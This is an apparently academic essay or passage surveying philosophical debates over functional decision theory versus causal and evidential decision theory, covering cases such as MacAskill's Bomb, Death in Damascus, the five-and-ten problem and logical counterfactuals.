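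In May 2020, a reader posted a reply to Schwarz by the LessWrong user dxu. Schwarz assumes that the person facing the blackmailer is real, dxu argued, when she could be a hypothetical version whose response determines whether the real person gets blackmailed. On this view, someone who finds herself refusing is probably the hypothetical version. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was the real one. He seems entitled to that, and FDT's defenders would do better to rely on the plainer argument about policies. But that argument shows only that refusing was the best plan, not that someone should stick to the plan after it has failed.

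The philosopher William MacAskill (2019) raises the stakes in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. In his problem, Bomb, you must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and you will burn slowly to death if you take that box. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of you and put the bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that you would take Right. She left a note saying that she had predicted Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion times. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn from your example.

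Under CDT and EDT, you should take Right and pay the $100, whereas under FDT you should take Left. Judged before the prediction, a policy of taking Left costs nothing if the predictor foresees it and leaves the box empty, which is almost certain. The chance of burning to death is one in a trillion trillion. A policy of taking Right costs $100 nearly every time. Taking Left is therefore the better policy for anyone who values avoiding that death at less than a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

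MacAskill thinks this advice is worse than anything CDT or EDT recommends. He says it violates Guaranteed Payoffs, his principle that if you are certain what situation you are in and what each option will give you, you should take the option that gives you the most. If the predictor were perfect, Soares could reply that a person who would take Left never sees the bomb, but MacAskill gives the predictor a tiny error rate, so such a person could see it.

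Demski answers in the comments that nobody should state a decision problem without a definite account of how agents come to be in it. He calls this account the "construction" and would judge agents by how well they do under it as a whole. In Bomb, the construction includes the predictor's error rate, and agents who would take Left do better than agents who would take Right in all but one case in a trillion trillion. He compares complaining about that one case to complaining about a bet at excellent odds because it happened to lose. He cites the exchange for a different kind of problem, where the construction breaks down when someone tries to put certain agents into it. Like Soares, he thinks such a breakdown can count in a decision theory's favour.

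MacAskill had seen an earlier form of this reply and thought it proved too much. Suppose you once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but have since tasted both and prefer hummus. He says that, judged by your old expectations, you should choose avocado, which is silly. Demski replies that an updateless agent chooses a response to each thing she might learn, so even by her old expectations, "eat whichever I turn out to like" is better than "eat avocado regardless". This seems right, since ignoring an observation helps only when someone's treatment of the agent depends on how she would respond to it.

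Demski's argument about the odds doesn't settle what to do about the bomb. A critic can accept all of it and still hold that it is irrational to do something you know will make things worse. The lost bet is an imperfect comparison, because a gambler who has lost usually has no further choice to make, while the person in front of the boxes can still pay $100 and live.

Guaranteed Payoffs also has awkward results. In a problem devised by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver who is very good at detecting lies finds a hitchhiker dying in the desert. She will take him to the city only if he will pay her once they arrive. By then he is safe, he knows exactly what each option will give him, and paying only makes him poorer. Under Guaranteed Payoffs he should keep his money, but if he is someone who would keep it, the driver leaves him in the desert. Many people think he should pay, but they may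 be thinking of gratitude or honesty, which don't apply in the bomb case, where the predictor is dead.

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a defence of FDT from August 2025, bases its argument on the subjunctive dependence between agent and predictor, and attributes much of the criticism of FDT to confusion about problems like Newcomb's. But confusion about the dependence can't explain all of the criticism, because someone can accept that taking Left would have led to an empty box and still see that this box has a bomb in it.

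Another commenter on MacAskill's post thought that a version of Bomb succeeds as an objection to updateless theories, at least as advice for humans. If the simulated person also sees a bomb, someone looking at a bomb can't tell whether she is the simulation or the original. Taking Left is sensible if she cares equally about both, since the simulation's choice can save the original $100. But someone who cares only about herself, whichever of the two she is, has less reason to take it. The exchange's correspondent made much the same point by setting aside the welfare of "other instantiations". Many people are selfish in this way, though an engineer could build an AI system that isn't.

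### A right choice and a procedure worth having

MacAskill suspects that the two sides are answering different questions, one about what makes a choice right and the other about which procedure is best to follow. In chess, checkmate decides who has won, but a player who thought only about checkmate would play badly. She does better with rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out early. Similarly, a utilitarian can hold that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, and still advise people to keep their promises without calculating the effects on wellbeing.

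Philosophers usually offer CDT and EDT as accounts of which choice is right. MacAskill reads most claims that FDT agents "get more utility" as claims about which decision procedure is best to have. On that reading, FDT doesn't compete with CDT, and it may not be the best procedure either. Which procedure is best depends on what the world is like, and FDT agents might be punished for using FDT. Also, no human brain could run any of the three theories from moment to moment.

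He proposes to apply CDT separately to everything, including acts, characters, rules and procedures. It can then be right to defect in a particular prisoner's dilemma and also right to be a person who cooperates, if other people can tell what sort of person you are and treat you accordingly. The act of cooperating is still irrational on this view, but it comes from a character that is rational to have.

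This accounts for much of FDT's appeal, including the case for refusing blackmail if you can become a refuser before anyone thinks of blackmailing you. But applying CDT to characters can't justify refusing in retrocausal blackmail. By the time the system can change its character, the researcher already has the code, so no change can causally affect what he sees. CDT therefore recommends having the character of a payer as well as paying.

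Demski objects to separating the two questions. He thinks the best procedure should follow the best policy, and the best policy should consist of the best actions. He considers it a flaw in CDT that agents who follow it would often choose to replace it with something more like FDT. MacAskill's side can answer that a standard may be correct even if, by that standard, people should not think about it, as is perhaps true of utilitarianism. Both positions are coherent, but they differ over whether "rational" describes an act on its own or the way of deciding that produced it.

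In July 2026, a contributor to LessWrong tried to get past this impasse by recasting the view as a theory of commitment. Everyone agrees that it can help to bind yourself in advance. You could therefore commit now to acting in every future situation as you would have wanted to bind yourself to act. Someone who had done this would refuse the blackmailer, pay the driver and take the box with the bomb, much as FDT advises. She would be keeping a commitment made by her past self, who accepted a tiny risk of death to avoid a near-certain cost. She needn't believe that she can change the past, or that burning to death is the rational choice.

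Soares said something similar in 2017 when he described his own commitment and the human ability to follow through on promises. The newer version drops his claim that taking the worse option can be the rational act, so causal decision theorists should find it easier to accept. They can still say that a person in front of the bomb should break her commitment if she can. Whether anyone could keep it is a psychological question. Soares allows that some people may lack the willpower to follow the correct decision theory, just as some lack the will to follow the correct moral theory, but he doesn't think this would make the theory wrong.

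## What it means to suppose that the algorithm had chosen otherwise

An FDT agent compares what would follow from each output her algorithm might give, although it will give only one. In blackmail and Newcomb problems, most readers can work out what these suppositions imply themselves. Death in Damascus, a puzzle the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed in 1978, shows how much the agent's decision depends on them.

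### An appointment with Death

In Soares and Levinstein's version, Death meets a woman in Damascus and tells her he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. She values her life at $1,000, and she will die if she and Death are in the same city then. Death chose his city yesterday by predicting hers, and he can't change it now. His predictions are perfect, and she knows all of this.

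Suppose that she follows CDT and is 90% sure she will stay. She is then 90% sure that Death will be in Damascus, and she uses that figure for both options because her choice doesn't causally affect where he goes. Staying saves her only if he is in Aleppo, so it is worth 0.1 × $1,000 = $100. Fleeing is worth 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899. She therefore leans towards fleeing, but as she becomes surer that she will flee, she also becomes surer that Death is in Aleppo, and then staying looks better. A program that applied the CDT formula and corrected its beliefs after each answer would alternate between staying and fleeing forever.

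The philosophers James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius each proposed a repair. The agent treats every calculation as evidence about what she will do, adjusts her beliefs a little and calculates again. She stops when the two options are worth the same. If p is her probability of staying, this happens when

1,000(1 − p) = 1,000p − 1

which gives p = 0.5005. She ends up 50.05% confident that she will stay and 49.95% confident that she will flee. Joyce thinks she may then do either, or toss a coin. Arntzenius thinks CDT settles only what she should believe at that point. Soares and Levinstein assume that she tosses a mental coin with those odds, which Death can predict. She dies in either city, and nearly half the time she has also wasted $1.

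An FDT agent stays in Damascus. Death's prediction depends on the same function as her act, so if the function output "flee", she would die in Aleppo and be $1 poorer than if it output "stay" and she died in Damascus. An EDT agent stays too, because fleeing would be evidence that Death is in Aleppo.

### What counts as a best response

In the exchange that MIRI published, the correspondent objects that this problem breaks the usual assumptions about rational agents. If Death is certain to find a CDT agent, either the agent is wrong about where she will go or she fails to make the best response to her beliefs. Game theorists normally assume that a player makes neither mistake, so the correspondent thinks it is unfair to say what game theorists would recommend here.

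Soares answers that "best response" presupposes a view about counterfactuals. If an agent believes that she will stay in Damascus and that Death will be there, fleeing is her best response only if Death would still have been in Damascus had she fled. If he would have been in Aleppo, her best response is to stay, and she can be both rational and right about what she will do. Soares counts it in FDT's favour that its agents can be both in more problems than CDT agents can. EDT agents can also be both in this problem, so the argument works only against CDT.

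The correspondent also defends the CDT agent by saying she would surely notice that her plan can't work. Soares agrees, but the CDT formula makes her choose as if Death's location were independent of her act, whatever she knows. To act on what she knows, she would have to respect a logical connection, not a causal one, as an FDT agent does. Every deterministic chooser has to consider things that can't happen, so the question for Soares is "which impossibilities are the right ones to imagine". He thinks escaping a perfect predictor is a wrong one.

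In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz rejects Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a CDT agent imagines her body doing one thing while her decision function outputs another. He says that someone who considers taking one box is considering a scenario in which her decision function outputs one-boxing, which is not impossible. He adds that the versions of CDT by David Lewis, Joyce and Brian Skyrms certainly don't rely on impossible propositions.

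Schwarz seems right that CDT doesn't require this split between the agent and her function. But in the scenario a CDT agent imagines, Death still makes a mistake. If Death is merely very reliable, that scenario is unlikely but possible. If the problem statement says that Death never errs, the scenario contradicts it, though a causal theorist can reply that the statement covers what Death in fact gets right, not what he would have got right if she had acted differently.

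### A coin that Death cannot predict

Arif Ahmed, the defender of EDT, devised a case in 2014 that is harder for CDT to handle. In Soares and Levinstein's version, travel to Aleppo is free, and a stranger offers the agent a truly random coin for $1. Death can predict whether she will buy it but not how it will land. If she flips the coin to choose her city, she has a 50% chance of surviving. Otherwise she is certain to die.

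A CDT agent refuses the coin because, whatever she believes about Death's location, at least one city seems to offer her a 50% chance or better of surviving. Going there therefore seems worth at least $500, while the coin is worth $499. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine her explaining, "I'd rather take my chances with certain death." FDT and EDT agents buy the coin.

Schwarz answers Ahmed in a blog post, *Dicing with death*. He points out that if deliberation leaves an agent undecided, something has to break the tie, and much depends on whether Death can predict that tie-breaker. Suppose survival is worth 10 and the coin costs a small fee, d. If Death can predict neither the tie-breaker nor the coin, an undecided CDT agent averages 5, while an EDT agent who buys the coin averages 5 − d. If Death can predict only the coin, the CDT agent still averages 5, but EDT allows going straight to Aleppo,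 where Death will be waiting.

In Ahmed's case, Death can predict the tie-breaker but not the coin. Schwarz argues that a CDT agent's deliberation can't end in indecision here, because an undecided agent knows she will die, and every option looks better than that. But it can't end with the coin either. Once she is sure she will toss it, she has no idea where Death is, and going straight to Aleppo offers the same even chance of survival without the fee. So she can't settle on any choice or on staying undecided.

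He admits that this is "a little awkward" but finds it intuitive. Suppose she had to give up both her arms to get the coin. If she is confident that she will do so, she should notice that walking to Aleppo looks just as safe. He says decision theory may give no advice in such cases, or may need a further rule for choosing among unstable options, of which the coin scores best. This answers the charge that CDT tells her to refuse the coin. But unless someone adds the further rule, CDT gives her no advice in a situation where most people would know what to do.

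In the undergraduate dissertation *On Dicing with Death*, Lu objects to the story itself because it leaves unexplained how Death can foresee everything about a person except a coin toss. Lu doubts that the intuition in favour of the coin would remain once this was explained.

Soares and Levinstein grant that some version of CDT might buy the coin, so they add a case in which better deliberation doesn't help CDT. The agent can now also pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Anyone who dies there gets to talk with the gods, which she values at $1,501, so dying on Olympus is worth a net $500 to her. Escaping Death is worth $1,000, so surviving on Olympus is a net loss of $1. Wherever Death is, she would do better in either city than on the mountain, so a CDT agent never climbs it. She dies in one of the cities and gets nothing, while FDT and EDT agents climb and get $500. Supporters of any standard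 form of CDT have to accept this result, as they accept leaving Newcomb's problem with $1,000.

### A graph that someone has to draw

FDT's answers look easy in these stories because everyone can see what Death would have predicted. A general rule is much harder to write down. A function's output on a given input is a mathematical fact, so an FDT agent needs logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would be true if such a fact were different.

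Ideally, Yudkowsky and Soares would use an operator called "true". It would take any logical sentence, such as "the twin prime conjecture is false", and return the agent's probabilities for everything else, supposing that sentence is true. The agent could apply it to "my function outputs *stay*". But they write that it isn't clear how to define this operator, so they instead give the agent a graph of everything that depends on her function's output and use Pearl's "do" operation on it. In Death in Damascus, the graph has one arrow from the output to her act and another to Death's location.

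Somebody has to supply those arrows, and although Pearl explained how to work out causal structure from observation and experiment, nobody has done the same for logical structure. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT, and they aren't sure Pearl's framework can solve it.

The same FDT formula can give different answers depending on how the arrows in the graph are drawn. In a problem by the philosopher Andy Egan, you can press a button that kills all psychopaths. You would like a world without them, but you are fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button, and you would much rather live with psychopaths than die. Soares and Levinstein draw an arrow from the function's output to whether you are a psychopath, because psychopaths just are people who would do such things. An FDT agent then doesn't press the button. Soares and Levinstein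 also mention another possible graph, in which psychopathy partly controls the act, as the lesion does in Murder Lesion. On that graph, the agent's choice doesn't affect whether she is a psychopath, and pressing may be best.

FDT also needs a measure of similarity between algorithms, since few predictors run an exact copy of the agent's algorithm. The correspondent suggests a model in which two agents act at random but share some features, such as their average behaviour, and each may have picked up private information since their algorithms diverged. Soares thinks this is general enough if the probabilities can come from any computer program. The model can describe how often two agents act alike, but an FDT agent also has to know how much of that agreement comes from a shared computation, because she should ignore the part that is coincidence.

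Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether the agent could avoid impossible suppositions by asking what would happen if she used a *different* function, which is at least possible. But the predictor studied the function she really uses. For the prediction to match her act, she would have to imagine the predictor forecasting as if her real function behaved like the new one, which brings back the impossible supposition.

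Schwarz wonders why the agent can't simply suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act in this problem, as some possible agents are. This works when a predictor examines her, because the predictor would then have examined a different kind of agent. It helps less with a twin who grew up independently, since changing the agent's character wouldn't change the twin's.

### Schwarz's three worries

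In his referee report, Schwarz raises three problems with supposing something mathematically false. One comes from proofs by contradiction. To show that there is no largest prime, mathematicians suppose that there is one and accept whatever follows, including contradictions. But anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. So if FDT in fact recommends one-boxing, supposing that it recommends two-boxing implies that the box would be empty, that it would contain a million dollars, and that it would contain a round square.

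Schwarz also doubts that the agent's revised beliefs would be coherent. She presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, but basic arithmetic may entail that her function does not give the supposed output. She would then be certain of some facts while denying what follows from them, which violates the laws of probability. Yudkowsky and Soares claim support from a theorem of Joyce's about rational preference, but he points out that it assumes coherence.

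His remaining worry is about what else to hold fixed when we imagine FDT recommending a different act in this problem. If its recommendation in some unrelated problem changes too, FDT could recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different situation.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. FDT agents also need only a narrow range of these suppositions, mainly about how predictions of their own actions would change, and people handle these fairly well in daily life.

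This reply is good evidence that useful methods exist, but it covers the easier case, in which a mathematician supposes that an open conjecture is false without knowing that this is impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares's FDT agent, however, is already almost certain that she will take one box when she asks what would happen if she took two. The graph keeps the supposition from implying everything, because she recalculates only the variables that the arrows lead to from the one she changes. It also has a separate variable for her function's output on each input, so she can change one without changing the others. Both protections depend on someone having drawn the right graph, and neither restores coherence in Schwarz's sense.

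### Five dollars or ten

An agent that looked for these connections by proving theorems about its own code could go badly wrong. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant 2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, illustrates this with the five-and-ten problem. An agent that wants only money can take either $5 or $10. It knows its own source code, and it searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds a proof of one where x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

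With enough time to search for proofs, the agent always takes the $5. Consider the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If the agent found a proof of this, it would take the $5, which would make the first half true. The second half would also be true, because the agent wouldn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of the statement would make it true, and the agent can prove this. By Löb's theorem, any system that can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true can also prove the statement itself. The agent therefore finds the proof, which Demski and Garrabrant call a spurious proof, and takes the $5.

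They argue that a little uncertainty often doesn't help. An agent that is 95% sure it faces this problem can make the same mistake within that 95%. The cosmic ray example also shows that a small chance of acting differently can make the alternative look worse than it is.

The usual remedy is the "chicken rule", under which the agent takes any action it proves it will not take. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes this as a willingness to defy a proof about one's own choice. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent can easily prove that taking the $10 would yield $10. If it could also prove that taking the $10 would yield $0, it could conclude that it won't take the $10. The rule would then make it take the $10, and its conclusion would be false. A sound system proves no falsehoods, so the spurious proof can't exist. Soares's thesis applies here almost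 literally, since the agent's readiness to defy the proof makes the proof inconsistent.

The rule removes some bad suppositions but doesn't supply good ones. An agent could try to learn the consequences of its actions by occasionally taking one at random, at moments it can't foresee. Demski and Garrabrant object with the example of an agent applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can read its source code. A single unpredictable theft might go unpunished, so the applicant could learn that stealing is beneficial. But an applicant whose code made it steal routinely would never get the job. An agent therefore learns the wrong lesson from random trials when someone is predicting it, which is where FDT is supposed to help.

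### Agents that predict each other

A further difficulty is that when two agents predict each other, their reasoning may never end. In matching pennies, two players each put down a coin. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. If the first player works out what the second will do, the second can work that out and switch, the first can then switch in response, and so on.

In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) solve this with an idealised oracle, which Soares mentions in the exchange. The oracle answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it, such as whether a player will choose heads more than half the time. A player could ask about itself and do the opposite of any fixed answer, so the oracle answers some questions at random. In matching pennies, the stable outcome is for both players to choose heads half the time, and each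 is then right about the other. Unlike textbook game theory, this approach doesn't require listing the players separately from their surroundings.

These agents still choose by CDT, however, so the result doesn't show how an FDT agent should work out what would follow from a different output.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) makes the oracles a little more realistic. A computer can approximate some of them ever more closely, although it can never confirm that it has reached the final answer. Players who use these oracles and initially give the other players' real strategies some probability eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium. According to the paper itself, the assumption that all the players share one oracle is hard to justify. The paper again studies what agents can learn about each other, not logical counterfactuals.

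*Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) examines the philosopher Simon Huttegger's version of EDT, which develops the tickle defence. As the agent deliberates, she learns more about her own beliefs and desires, until her act is no longer evidence about anything outside her control. In Newcomb's problem, this leads an EDT agent to take both boxes, as a CDT agent does.

Khan shows that CDT and EDT don't converge so easily in the Death in Damascus case. She sets the value of survival at 10 and the cost of fleeing at 1. Let r be the probability that Death is in Aleppo if the agent stays, and q the probability that he is there if the agent flees. Staying is worth 10r and fleeing is worth 9 − 10q, so staying is better whenever r + q is more than 0.9. If deliberation moves r and q towards each other at the same rate, their sum stays the same, so the agent's starting beliefs determine the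 choice. With a 99% accurate Death, r is 0.01 and q is 0.99, so the EDT agent stays. Joyce's CDT agent would flee with probability 0.474, and the EDT agent reaches that figure only under very special assumptions.

She does what an FDT agent would do, but by the end of her deliberation both r and q are 0.5. She stays in Damascus thinking she has an even chance of escaping a predictor who is right 99% of the time. Her deliberation has removed the connection between her choice and Death's location, which an FDT agent keeps, so this approach can't replace a theory of logical counterfactuals.

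Sjölander's *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) reports that there is still no consensus on problems like these. It criticises Levinstein and Soares for asserting that EDT gets Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus right, and CDT gets them wrong, without defining what it means for a theory to perform well. It also criticises decision theorists for often using causal diagrams as aids to intuition rather than as exact mathematical objects. That criticism applies more strongly to FDT's logical arrows.

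Sjölander would write each problem as a set of equations, one for each variable, and judge a theory by how a population would fare if everyone had to follow it. This would give a definite meaning to claims that one kind of agent "does better". To suppose a different act, one replaces the act's equation with a fixed value and recalculates whatever depends on it. This changes what an agent does but not any mathematical facts, so it doesn't tell an FDT agent how to suppose that her function had a different output.
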